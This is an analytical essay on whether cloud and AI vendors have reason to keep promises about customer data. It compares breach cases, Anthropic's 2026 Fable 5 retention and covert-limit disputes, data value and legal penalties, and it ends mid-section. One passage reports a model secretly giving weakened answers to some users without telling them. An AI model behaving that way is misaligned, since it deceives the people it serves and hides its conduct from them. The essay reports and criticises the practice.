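On March 20, 2025, someone offered to sell six million records that they said came from Oracle's cloud, including encrypted passwords. SecurityWeek's *Oracle Confirms Cloud Hack* reports that the seller had first tried to extort $20 million from Oracle. The company replied, "There has been no breach of Oracle Cloud." The seller then released customer records, evidence of access to an Oracle server, and what appeared to be a recording of an internal meeting. Several customers confirmed to journalists that the leaked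 data was theirs.

Oracle began telling customers privately that someone had got into an old system. Customers told the security researcher Kevin Beaumont that these notices were only verbal. A later email, quoted in Computing's *Oracle still denying confirmed data breach*, repeated the denial but admitted that a hacker had taken user names from "two obsolete servers". Those servers belonged to Oracle Cloud Classic, an older service, so the original denial may have been literally accurate, though few customers would have understood it that way. The description of the servers as obsolete is also doubtful, because the leak contained data from late 2024 and 2025.

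The careful wording gave Oracle more time. Almost four weeks after the data went on sale, CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, still called the scope and impact of the incident "unconfirmed".

Oracle's cloud revenue rose 27% in the quarter that ended in May 2025 (Oracle, 2025) and 39% over the following financial year (Oracle, 2026). These figures are nearly useless for judging the effect of the denial, because most of the growth came from very large contracts for AI computing. Revenue from cloud applications, such as accounting software, is a better guide. It grew 12% in the quarter of the denial and 11% in the following year. If the breach accounted for the entire slowdown, it cost Oracle about 1% of this revenue, or roughly $140 million in the year.

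### The cases compared

| Company | What customers relied on | How the failure surfaced | Time until the public knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | Only authorised people can read email | A customer noticed odd entries in a premium log | About two months after the first access | Cloud revenue up 23%; chief executive stayed on a reduced bonus |
| Snowflake, 2024 | Safe storage, with customers guarding their passwords | Thieves sold the data | Several weeks | Customers up 19%; existing ones spent more |
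| DigiNotar, 2011 | Certificates go only to a website's real owner | A victim saw a browser warning | About two months | Bankruptcy within weeks |
| Zoom, 2020 | End-to-end encryption | Journalists checked the claim | About four years | Explosive growth; founder stayed |
| IPVanish, 2016 | No logs | A court document | Two years | Survived under a new owner |
| Google+, 2018 | Private profile details stay private | The press learned of an internal memo | Seven months after Google found the bug | Consumer service closed; $350 million for investors |
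| Uber, 2016 | Safe storage and honest answers to regulators | A new chief executive investigated | About a year | Revenue up 42%; security chief fired and convicted |
| Oracle, 2025 | Safe storage | A hacker offered the data for sale | Reportedly about two months | Cloud revenue up 39%, mostly because of AI |

### When customers leave and when they stay

Leaving a cloud provider is expensive. Suppose the manufacturer with the confidential supply contract keeps its email, files and order system with one provider. To move, it would have to copy years of records, rewrite the software that depends on them, retrain its staff and perhaps pay two providers for a while. If this costs $2 million, and the manufacturer would pay an extra $300,000 a year for a provider it trusted more, it would need almost seven years to recover the cost, and the new provider might also have a scandal in that time.

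Such switching costs reduce the exposure loss, λ. They also mean that a cloud company's revenue overstates its trust rent, because customers who stay only to avoid the expense of leaving aren't paying for trust. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked, so better alternatives existed, at least in this respect, but that was not enough to make a government department that runs on Microsoft's software switch.

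New customers have no such ties, so a provider that loses their trust should see its growth slow over several years, though the slowdown would be hard to spot in the figures. Microsoft's cloud revenue grew by 23%. Growth of 25% would have added more than $2 billion, but nobody can tell whether revenue would have grown that much without any loss of trust. The growth figures rule out little beyond customers leaving en masse. They are compatible with the loss of around 1% of company value that studies of data breaches typically find.

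Customers may not leave even when switching is easy. VPN subscribers and Uber's passengers could have gone elsewhere with little effort, but they first had to hear about the failure, care about it, and believe that a competitor's promise was worth more. PureVPN's customers could have moved to IPVanish after the October 2017 affidavit, but they wouldn't have learned until 2018 that IPVanish had kept records too.

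A company that only sends requests to an AI model is less tied to its supplier than one whose files and email are stored in a cloud service. If its software can use another model without major changes, it might leave faster than Microsoft's customers did. DigiNotar's collapse shows how fast a business can fail when a few powerful intermediaries can replace it without losing anything themselves. Small inference providers face this danger, but the largest AI labs hardly do.

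### What thieves reveal

The thefts at Snowflake's customers and at Oracle became public because the thieves wanted money. They had to advertise the data and prove it was genuine, which gave journalists and customers evidence of the thefts. At DigiNotar, the intruder's use of a false certificate set off a warning. The planted keys in the Dragos study worked the same way.

A vendor that secretly trains on the manufacturer's contract has no reason to sell or advertise it. The short delays in the table, from several weeks to two months, are therefore weak evidence of how long secret training would stay hidden. The delays of four years at Zoom and two years at IPVanish are more relevant, because in both cases the company itself had broken the promise and nobody was trying to sell anything.

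Once the thieves had taken Uber's money and gone quiet, everyone else who knew about the theft had a reason to keep it secret, and it took a change of chief executive to bring it out. Khosrowshahi, the new chief executive, could blame the old management without losing anything Uber needed. A new head of an AI lab might likewise discover that a predecessor had trained on customers' files, but disclosing that might mean withdrawing the lab's best model.

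## How customers responded when AI vendors changed or hid their terms

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had offered to the public. Two of the conditions angered customers. Businesses had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's replies for 30 days, and the model would give weaker answers to some requests about AI development without telling the user. Anthropic published both conditions, so the disputes that followed show how customers react when a vendor discloses a practice they dislike.

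### Why Anthropic wanted to keep prompts for 30 days

Some business customers had zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced mandatory data retention for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5, with some safeguards removed for vetted organisations. The retention rule also covered customers who bought access through another company. Anthropic promised not to train new models on the stored data and said it would log every time an employee viewed it.

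Customers with zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreements had to switch retention on before they could use Fable 5. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* describes the rule as overriding those earlier agreements, but Anthropic did not start storing data that customers expected it to discard. GitHub (2026), whose Copilot assistant offers programmers a choice of models, left Fable 5 off by default and noted that all other Claude models stayed under ZDR. Anthropic therefore revised its terms openly, and customers who ignored the change kept their old protection but could not use the best model.

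Anthropic argued that some attacks are only visible across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping one will work, and a system that keeps no record of past requests can't connect them. Anthropic later added that some misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers. These reasons seem genuine, since OpenAI, which stood to gain from disagreeing, also says that serious risks may only show up across several interactions.

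Customers could object to the retention rule without suspecting Anthropic of lying, because thieves can steal stored data and courts can demand it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that a court in the New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never kept their data. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the new models because storing proprietary data conflicted with privacy rules. A bank that declined the models for this reason was complying with regulation rather than punishing Anthropic.

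### Twelve weeks of pressure

Microsoft reacted within a day to Anthropic's data retention policy for Claude Fable 5. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* relays a report that the company was limiting its employees' use of the model while its lawyers studied the policy. Microsoft told staff to use its own alternatives, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*. But it kept selling Fable 5 to its customers, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft tells employees to avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Microsoft apparently saw the policy as a threat to its own secrets but not as a reason to stop doing business with Anthropic.

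The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on questions it keeps private, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. A lab that stores such questions could later train on them. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath raised the same concern.

Nobody can measure the rule's effect from Fable 5's June sales, because the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend the model on June 12. The restrictions ended 18 days later, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). There is anecdotal evidence of anger, though, from an adviser to companies who said many had an "almost allergic reaction" to the rule (quoted in Forlini, *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, 2026). His firm works closely with Anthropic, so he had little reason to exaggerate, but he spoke anonymously and gave no figures.

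In an August 14 risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that its data-logging requirement would be unpopular and pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. On August 19, OpenAI instead reaffirmed zero data retention for eligible customers and previewed a way to monitor misuse without keeping their data.

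The next day, according to The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*, Anthropic's Sholto Douglas confirmed that the company was preparing something similar, with the stored data kept on infrastructure the customer controls. Anthropic had been working on this with more than 100 customers, so OpenAI's post can't have started the work, though it may have hastened the announcement. Anthropic says its conversations included a quarter of America's 100 largest companies and all the American banks that regulators consider important to the global financial system. On September 1, twelve weeks after the launch, Anthropic restored ZDR for eligible customers until the new system was ready.

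Smaller customers may have gained less. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* warns that applying for the new system doesn't guarantee access. Unless Anthropic has told an organisation that it is eligible for ZDR, the organisation must still accept 30 days' retention to use Anthropic's best models. The manufacturer with the confidential supply contract might be one of these organisations.

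It is hard to say how much of the retreat was due to pressure from customers and how much to competition from OpenAI. The two probably reinforced each other, since a customer's threat to leave is more credible when a competitor offers what it wants. Later sales won't settle the question, because Anthropic made other changes at the same time. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company also released an improved model, Fable 5.1, and cut the price of reusing already processed information by 75%.

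### Weakened answers that users would not notice

The other condition appeared in Fable 5's system card, a 319-page document about the model's abilities and risks. According to the original passage, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic would limit the quality of answers to requests about frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train a large model or designing AI chips. It could do this by altering the prompt or adjusting the model, and the user would see no sign of it. Anthropic handled requests about hacking or biology openly, passing them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

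Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those few customers could be large. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations sent as many requests as others, about 30% of their requests would get weakened answers. The real share was probably lower, because AI developers tend to be heavy users, but some could still have received weakened answers every day.

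According to the revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company limited Fable 5 because it worried that the model would help other developers build dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models. Anthropic later explained why it hid the limits, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes time. Anthropic said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly, which would let it launch quickly and affect very few innocent requests.

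This makes some sense against someone determined to evade the rules. But a researcher flagged by mistake would not have known to complain, so neither users nor Anthropic could easily have found out how many innocent requests the safeguard caught.

Protests began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, calling the hidden limits "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic research leader, also criticised the policy. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons not to help other companies develop frontier models, but calls the original policy a serious mistake.

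Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and said it would make the safeguards visible. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice to the user, and customers whose own software calls the model would receive a reason for each refusal. The company warned that the change might catch more innocent requests, and it kept the limits in place. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company said the limits also stopped foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips.

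Anthropic could back down much faster here than on retention because the change affected few requests and the mechanism for visible fallback already existed. It had also filed confidentially to sell shares to the public just over a week before the launch, which gave it another reason to end a scandal quickly.

### Critics with something to sell

Some large firms remained suspicious after Anthropic retreated on retention. On September 14, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* described growing "paranoia" among them. Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026) summarises the report, which relied at least partly on anonymous sources. The chipmaker Nvidia was using Anthropic's models only for less sensitive tasks. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, wanted an irrevocable ZDR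 guarantee before offering the models to its customers. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm, had barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work.

Neither the companies nor the labs immediately answered Reuters' questions. Reuters doesn't say when the restrictions began, so some may date from June.

Several of these critics would profit if customers distrusted the leading labs. Nvidia has its own Nemotron models and sells chips to companies that want to run AI themselves. Microsoft was using the dispute to promote isolated cloud environments and its own AI. In July its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had warned businesses that they "pay for intelligence twice", once in money and once in the knowledge they reveal. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, gave a similar warning, and Palantir gains if its customers see AI models as interchangeable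 parts of its software.

A commercial interest doesn't make these warnings wrong. A company that bars its employees from using a better model also loses the benefit of that model, which makes the restriction more convincing than a speech. But Nvidia and Microsoft had their own models to fall back on, so they may have lost little. Booz Allen's ban is better evidence of real concern because the firm isn't known for selling a rival model.

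Some of the worries went beyond what the labs had announced. Reuters mentions claims that OpenAI may have trained on user data to help solve a mathematics problem, but gives no evidence for them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports unease about metadata, the information that OpenAI and Anthropic collect about how businesses use their services. Anthropic says it aggregates and anonymises this information, and OpenAI says the information helps it understand how customers use its services. Customers can't check these statements, so even an honest lab may lose business because it can't prove their suspicions wrong.

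Forlini describes growing interest in open models, which a company can download and run on computers it controls. The company then doesn't have to trust the lab's promise about data, but it needs more expertise, and the models may be worse at work such as coding or financial analysis. Forlini doesn't say how many companies have switched. Many may have asked about open models mainly to get better terms from their current vendor.

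### Did individual users have the same power?

Suppose a bank pays an AI vendor $48 million a year, as much as 200,000 subscribers paying $20 a month. The bank has lawyers to read new terms, and it can threaten to leave with a single phone call. Each subscriber may waste an evening reading them and can threaten to withdraw only $240 a year. Vendors therefore have more reason to give way to banks than to subscribers, though earlier disputes were less one-sided than this would suggest.

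In March 2023, Zoom gave itself broad rights to use customers' data, including for AI training. The terms were public, but hardly anyone noticed them until a blog post about them spread online in August. Zoom quickly ruled out training AI models on customers' calls and chats. In May 2024, users of Slack, a workplace messaging service, discovered that it used customer data for machine learning by default and that employers had to email the company to opt out. Slack said that the data helped it recommend things such as channels and emojis, and that it did not train generative AI on customers' messages. It clarified its policy but continued to use customer data for machine learning by default.

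| Dispute | Who objected | What the vendor did | Time from first protests to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom's terms, 2023 | Mostly users online | Ruled out training AI on calls and chats | Days |
| Slack's policy, 2024 | Mostly users online | Clarified the wording, kept the default | Days |
| Anthropic's consumer terms, 2025 | Consumers and privacy researchers | Kept training on by default, with an opt-out | No reversal |
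| Fable 5's hidden limits, 2026 | AI researchers and developers | Made the limits visible but kept them | About a day |
| Fable 5's data retention, 2026 | Mostly large businesses | Restored ZDR for eligible customers | Twelve weeks |

Individuals got a response faster than the banks did, but they mostly won clearer wording or a notice. Zoom made the largest concession, and many of its users used it for work, so it also risked losing their employers' contracts. The researchers who objected to Fable 5's hidden limits were also unusual, since they had large audiences and could understand a technical passage in a 319-page document.

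Anthropic's consumer terms are the best test of what ordinary subscribers can achieve, and the company did not back down. This doesn't prove that subscribers were powerless, because those who objected could turn training off in the settings and so had less reason to leave. Anthropic may also have resisted harder because chats are useful for training. Still, consumers gained nothing from the 2026 retention dispute, because Anthropic already kept their chats and OpenAI's zero data retention doesn't cover free or personal subscription plans.

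### Published changes and hidden violations

In all five disputes, customers could read about the practice in the vendor's own documents, so the disputes provide almost no evidence about the exposure probability, p. They do show that large customers care about their data, which matters for the exposure loss, λ, but no vendor published the sales it had lost. Customers who rejected Fable 5 could keep buying older Claude models under ZDR, and Nvidia still gave Anthropic its less sensitive work.

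Another lapse at Anthropic shows how long a problem can stay hidden from outsiders. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop models from helping to build biological weapons were off for the contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. The public learned of this in August, from the same risk report that acknowledged the downside of the retention rule. The lapse was a failure of safety controls, not a broken promise about customers' data, and Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing it. But it lasted 11 months at one of the most closely watched AI companies, whereas critics found the paragraph about weakened answers within hours of its publication.

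Anthropic's decision to announce the retention rule is mildly reassuring, because a company with no respect for its zero-data-retention agreements could have tried to keep the data secretly. However, Anthropic would have had difficulty doing this with customers who use Claude through Amazon or Google, because their retained data stays in the cloud provider's systems and the provider might have noticed. Secret training would carry much less risk of discovery, so Anthropic's openness about retention is weaker evidence that it is honest about training.

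Customers' anger at announced changes can make secrecy more attractive to vendors. The hypothetical vendor has a trust rent of $1 billion a year and a discount factor of 0.9. If it announces an unpopular retention rule and loses 5% of that rent for one year, the rule costs it $50 million. If it secretly keeps the data for a year instead, with a 5% chance of exposure and a permanent loss of 5% of its trust rent if exposed, its expected loss is only $22.5 million. Secrecy becomes more expensive than disclosure once exposure would permanently cost the vendor more than about 11% of its trust rent. The British share-price study suggested a loss of about 12%, on similarly rough assumptions, so either choice could be the less expensive one.

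## What AI vendors stand to gain and lose by breaking a promise

Nobody outside the AI labs knows how much a business customer's files would improve a model, but the prices labs pay for other data give a rough idea. Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors comes to about $3,000 a book, although that money was paid to end a lawsuit rather than to buy a licence.

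A proposed sale in 2026 is closer to the manufacturer's supply contract. Google offered $10 million for Spirit Airlines' business data, with personal details removed. Brown (2026), in *Customer data for AI use*, notes that the data reportedly includes years of internal communications and operating records, and that Google said the data could help develop products and train models.

If Spirit Airlines' records cost $10 million, the data a vendor gets through a single supply contract must be worth very little. But a large lab has many customers. According to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026), more than 1,900 of Anthropic's customers each brought in at least $1 million in the year to September 2026. At Spirit's price, their records would be worth $19 billion. That is surely far too high, since a vendor receives only what customers send it, and a model learns much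 less from the hundredth insurer's files than from the first's. If these two limits cut the value by 99%, it would be $190 million.

### What private files add to other data

Labs already have public text, licensed archives, synthetic data from other models, and chats from users whose settings allow training. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic sell heavily subsidised subscriptions partly to get more of these chats. It cites an estimate that a $200 plan buys up to $8,000 worth of Claude or $14,000 worth of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. A programmer on a personal plan does much the same work as one at a bank, so a lab can collect a lot of useful data without breaking a promise.

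Experiments suggest that data from real use is valuable, but that a lab may not need much of it. In 2022, OpenAI trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on human feedback, and people preferred its replies to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger. A few tens of thousands of prompts were enough for this training. Many came from customers trying out models on OpenAI's website, where the company notified them of this use. In 2025, the coding company Cursor trained a model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

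Private files matter most when they contain knowledge that nobody has published. In Brown's example, a manufacturer's records show that a certain combination of vibration, temperature and maintenance history predicts a machine failure three weeks later. A model that wasn't trained on this pattern can't easily produce it. If a vendor trains a model on the records, the manufacturer's competitors may get better predictions without seeing a single document. Brown calls this a "knowledge leak" and points out that removing names beforehand or deleting the files afterwards doesn't prevent it.

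The manufacturer could lose far more from such a leak than the vendor gains. If the method saves the manufacturer $5 million a year compared with its competitors, the vendor might earn only a few thousand dollars from making those competitors slightly more satisfied. So a vendor's small gain doesn't guarantee that the customer's loss would be small.

A vendor can also profit from customers' data without training on it. Staff at the FTC warn that a company selling access to models could infer its customers' size and growth from their use of the service. Stratechery expects the labs to compete increasingly with software companies, many of which are their customers. A lab deciding which product to build next might find information about those customers' growth more useful than additional training data.

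### The charge that labs extract customers' know-how

In July 2026, Microsoft's Satya Nadella described prompts, the tools that AI agents use and users' corrections as "exhaust" from which models learn (Nolan, 2026, *Big Tech’s top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*). Corrections may be especially valuable, because an expert who corrects a model shows it both its mistake and the right answer. Palantir's Alex Karp made a similar charge and said that business customers were privately "livid" with their AI vendors.

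Nolan points out that Nadella and Karp both have products to sell to worried customers. But Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and Anthropic, so Nadella's warning could hurt his company's investments. Both men give good reasons to think customers' know-how is valuable, but Nolan's account contains no evidence that a lab broke a promise to get it.

Stratechery considers real-world use the most powerful way for a leading lab to improve its models. In June, it predicted that if Anthropic didn't lose many customers over its 30-day retention rule, the company would eventually train on the stored data. Anthropic softened the rule in September, so the prediction was never properly tested.

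A vendor may be able to get some of the benefit of breaking a promise without breaking it. Fish (2026), in *Alex Karp was right*, notes that OpenAI's business agreement protects "Customer Content", defined as what the customer sends and receives. Modern models write long intermediate notes that customers never see. Fish, who runs a data company, compares these notes to the notebook of a consultant who hands over a one-sentence answer and keeps the calculations. He argues that the agreement may not cover the notes, although they can contain facts from the customer's files.

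Fish offers no evidence that any lab trains on these notes, and a court might well decide that notes repeating a customer's prices are still the customer's content. The FTC's staff also warned that companies may be liable if they secretly train on customer data through "workarounds". But if Fish is right about the contract, a vendor that wants customers' know-how has less reason to break its promise, because it could get some of that know-how legally.

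Fish also mentions Anthropic's complaint that three Chinese labs generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. This shows that a strong model's replies are valuable to competitors. It is weaker evidence of the value of customers' files, since Anthropic can produce as many of Claude's replies as it likes.

### How much business a lab could lose

Anthropic published unusually detailed figures when it applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026. In the first half of the year, $13.1 billion of its $16.28 billion revenue came from businesses paying for what they used (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Many of these businesses could cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Revenue reached $16.96 billion in the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term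 compute*).

A few large customers could do a vendor a lot of damage by leaving. *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) relays a report that two unnamed customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, which would be about $550 million each. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) reports that some investors guess they are Cursor and GitHub Copilot, both of which let programmers choose competing models. If the guess is right, either company could move much of its business elsewhere without asking its users to learn a new product. By September 2026, Anthropic depended less on any one customer, with about 250 customers each bringing in at least $10 million a year.

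Other evidence suggests that many businesses can switch. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers in April 2026. Nolan reports that open models handled 29% of the traffic through a Vercel service that lets developers use models from several companies.

Price competition may make trust less profitable, as it did in the laboratory markets. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter, although increased use more than made up for it.

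Anthropic is also trying to make its revenue more secure. Kahn reports that it offers large customers discounts for signing multi-year contracts with minimum payments that they cannot cancel. In June, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue. A customer with such a contract might have to keep paying after a scandal unless it could prove a breach. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst says that Anthropic needs both to keep customers' trust and to become so embedded in their work that switching is almost impossible. A vendor embedded that deeply would have much less reason to worry about trust.

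The effect of distrust on sales is hard to isolate. In September 2026, Anthropic's existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier, but quarterly growth had slowed from 144% to 47%. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions the dispute over data retention as one reason for the slowdown, along with unpopular models and a strong competitor, but how much each contributed is unknown.

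The company's risk disclosures don't help much either. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that they even mention the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Lawyers tend to list every danger they can think of, because investors may sue over one that a company left out. A risk's presence on the list is therefore weak evidence of its size.

### A rough estimate of the loss

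Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year. If 80% of it still comes from businesses that pay by use, those customers bring in about $54 billion a year. Anthropic says it earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing, so this estimate assumes that losing those customers would cost it half of that revenue, or $27 billion, in profit. It also assumes that $10 billion of that profit depends on customers believing the company's promises about data. That $10 billion would be the trust rent, and it is the weakest number in the estimate.

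At the exposure loss of about 12% suggested by the British share-price study, a proven violation would cost $1.2 billion a year, or $10.8 billion in total with a discount factor of 0.9. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, cites a report that the company might be worth $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion when it sells shares. The $10.8 billion loss is less than 1% of that value, whereas the British study's average penalty of 2.31% would be at least $35 billion. The estimate may therefore be too low, partly because it ignores future growth.

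Fixed costs could make the loss worse. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, and much of it is due whether or not customers stay. But while computing power is scarce, Anthropic could use the spare capacity to serve other customers or train models.

### Does competition make labs impatient?

A lab that expects the next few years to decide who leads in AI may care little about what customers think of it in 2035. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as building AI that improves itself, and says the company claims it will lose to its competitors if it fails to do this. A lab that loses this race may have few customers left whatever its reputation, and the winner's product may be so good that customers buy it even if they don't trust the company.

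Suppose a lab's managers see a 40% chance each year that the race ends in one of these ways and trust stops mattering. If they otherwise discount next year's profit by 10%, their discount factor is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. The estimated loss from exposure then falls from $10.8 billion to about $1.4 billion. The gain from cheating may also rise, since a slightly better model is worth more to a company that thinks it must win within two years.

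But a lab needs a lot of money to keep competing. Franzen reports that one of Anthropic's equipment leases requires about $125 billion in rent over five years. If a lab lost a tenth of its business customers next year, its research could slow immediately, so even an impatient lab has some reason to protect its reputation. However, a lab with debts so large that it already expects to miss its payments has little left to lose from a scandal, and secretly using customers' data may look like a worthwhile gamble.

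A stock-market listing could lead a lab to give more weight to the long term, because its share price falls today if investors expect customers to leave over the next ten years. Managers who own shares would lose money immediately. But Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* expects a listing to create pressure for predictable growth and profit, which may conflict with what customers want on cost and trust. Executives may also be especially tempted to hide a problem in the months before the listing.

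Anthropic's structure should reduce the pressure from shareholders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders will control 50.1% of the general votes, and a trust with no financial stake will choose a majority of the board. The company must also balance profit against a public purpose. The founders can therefore ignore shareholders who want quick results, but they can also ignore shareholders who want to replace them after a scandal. On balance, going public probably makes secret training less attractive, mainly because investors can sue the company.

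### Which laws cover promises about data

Legal penalties add to the cost of exposure. If a vendor would have to pay F in fines and damages the year after a violation comes to light, honesty pays when

g ≤ δp[λπ/(1−δ) + F]

| Law | Does it cover a promise not to train on customers' files? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer protection law | Yes, including promises to businesses | The FTC |
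| Contract law | Yes, up to any valid limit on damages | The customer |
| US securities law | Only if the company misled investors about it | Investors and the SEC |
| Europe's data protection law, the GDPR | Only for personal data in the files | Regulators and the people concerned |
| California's SB 53 | No. It covers statements about catastrophic risk | The state's attorney general |

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars large AI developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million. A lab could break this law by lying about its tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons, but not by lying about whether it trained on a customer's supply contract.

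#### Deception and orders to delete models

The FTC can act against false promises wherever a company makes them, including in advertisements and terms of service. Its staff say that hiding an important fact or quietly changing the terms can also be illegal. They say the law protects business customers too, and that taking a business's competitively significant information may also break competition law.

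The FTC's 2023 case against Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, resembles a case of secret training. The FTC alleged that Ring had let employees and contractors view customers' private videos and had used videos to train algorithms without consent. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete certain videos and the models it had built from them. The FTC sent refunds to customers in 2024.

In an earlier case, Everalbum, a photo storage company, had told users that it would apply facial recognition only if they switched it on, but this was true only in some places. The final order, in 2021, required the company to delete the models it had developed with users' photos but imposed no fine.

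The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive promise, but it can seek penalties from one that breaks an earlier order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated a 2012 order, which resolved claims that it had deceived users about privacy. A vendor not under such an order may have more to fear from being ordered to delete a model than from a fine.

Deletion is a well-designed penalty because it takes away what the vendor gained. But the models in these cases were small parts of other products. If thousands of innocent businesses used a model, a regulator might hesitate to destroy it over a few forbidden files in its training data. The vendor may also have used the model to train its successors, and it is unclear whether a deletion order would cover them.

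Franzen reports that in October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic a demand for information on privacy, data protection and other subjects. The demand doesn't establish that Anthropic did anything wrong, and the company doesn't predict the outcome in its filing. Such a demand could still make a violation more likely to surface, since employees who mislead investigators can be prosecuted, as Uber's security chief was.

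#### Contracts, investors and European fines

Suppose the manufacturer pays its vendor $50,000 a year under terms that limit damages to 12 months' fees. Even if it proved that the vendor had trained on its contract, it could win at most $50,000, which might not cover its legal fees. It might recover more if it can show that the vendor harmed it deliberately. California's Supreme Court held in 2025 that a contract cannot limit a company's liability for wilful injury, but it allowed limits on damages for breach of contract alone. To recover more than the limit, a customer would therefore probably have to prove more than a breach, such as fraud or theft of a trade secret.

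Investors can recover money more easily than customers because a fall in the share price is a loss they can measure. Alphabet paid investors $350 million over the Google+ bug, almost 50 times what it paid the service's users. Facebook paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 to settle charges that it had described misuse of users' data as merely possible when it knew it had already happened. A lab that warns in its prospectus that employees "could" misuse customer data would risk similar charges if it knew that they already had.

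Securities law can also apply to small companies and to companies that falsely claim to use data. In 2024, the investment adviser Delphia agreed to pay $225,000 after the SEC accused it of claiming that its AI used clients' data when it did not.

Under the GDPR, regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with revenue of $68 billion, the maximum fine is about $2.7 billion. But the law protects only information about people, so it covers the names of the sales staff in the manufacturer's contract but not the prices.

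Actual fines can be much lower than the maximum. In December 2024, Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and challenged it in court, so the amount the regulator considered appropriate may not be what OpenAI finally pays. The case also did not concern a broken promise to business customers.

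### Three vendors compared

The table applies the honesty condition to three hypothetical vendors, leaving out legal penalties. The lab's numbers come from the estimates above, and the other numbers are only illustrations.

| | Large lab serving businesses | Consumer chatbot | Little-known inference provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | Trains on customers' files | Trains on chats of users who opted out | Sells customers' prompts to a lab |
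| Gain per year (g) | $200 million | $10 million | $500,000 |
| Trust rent per year (π) | $10 billion | $500 million | $1 million |
| Exposure loss (λ) | 12% | 5% | 80% |
| Exposure probability (p) | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| Discount factor (δ) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Expected loss per year of cheating | $540 million | $11 million | $37,000 |
| Lowest p that keeps it honest | 1.9% | 4.4% | 27% |

#### The large lab

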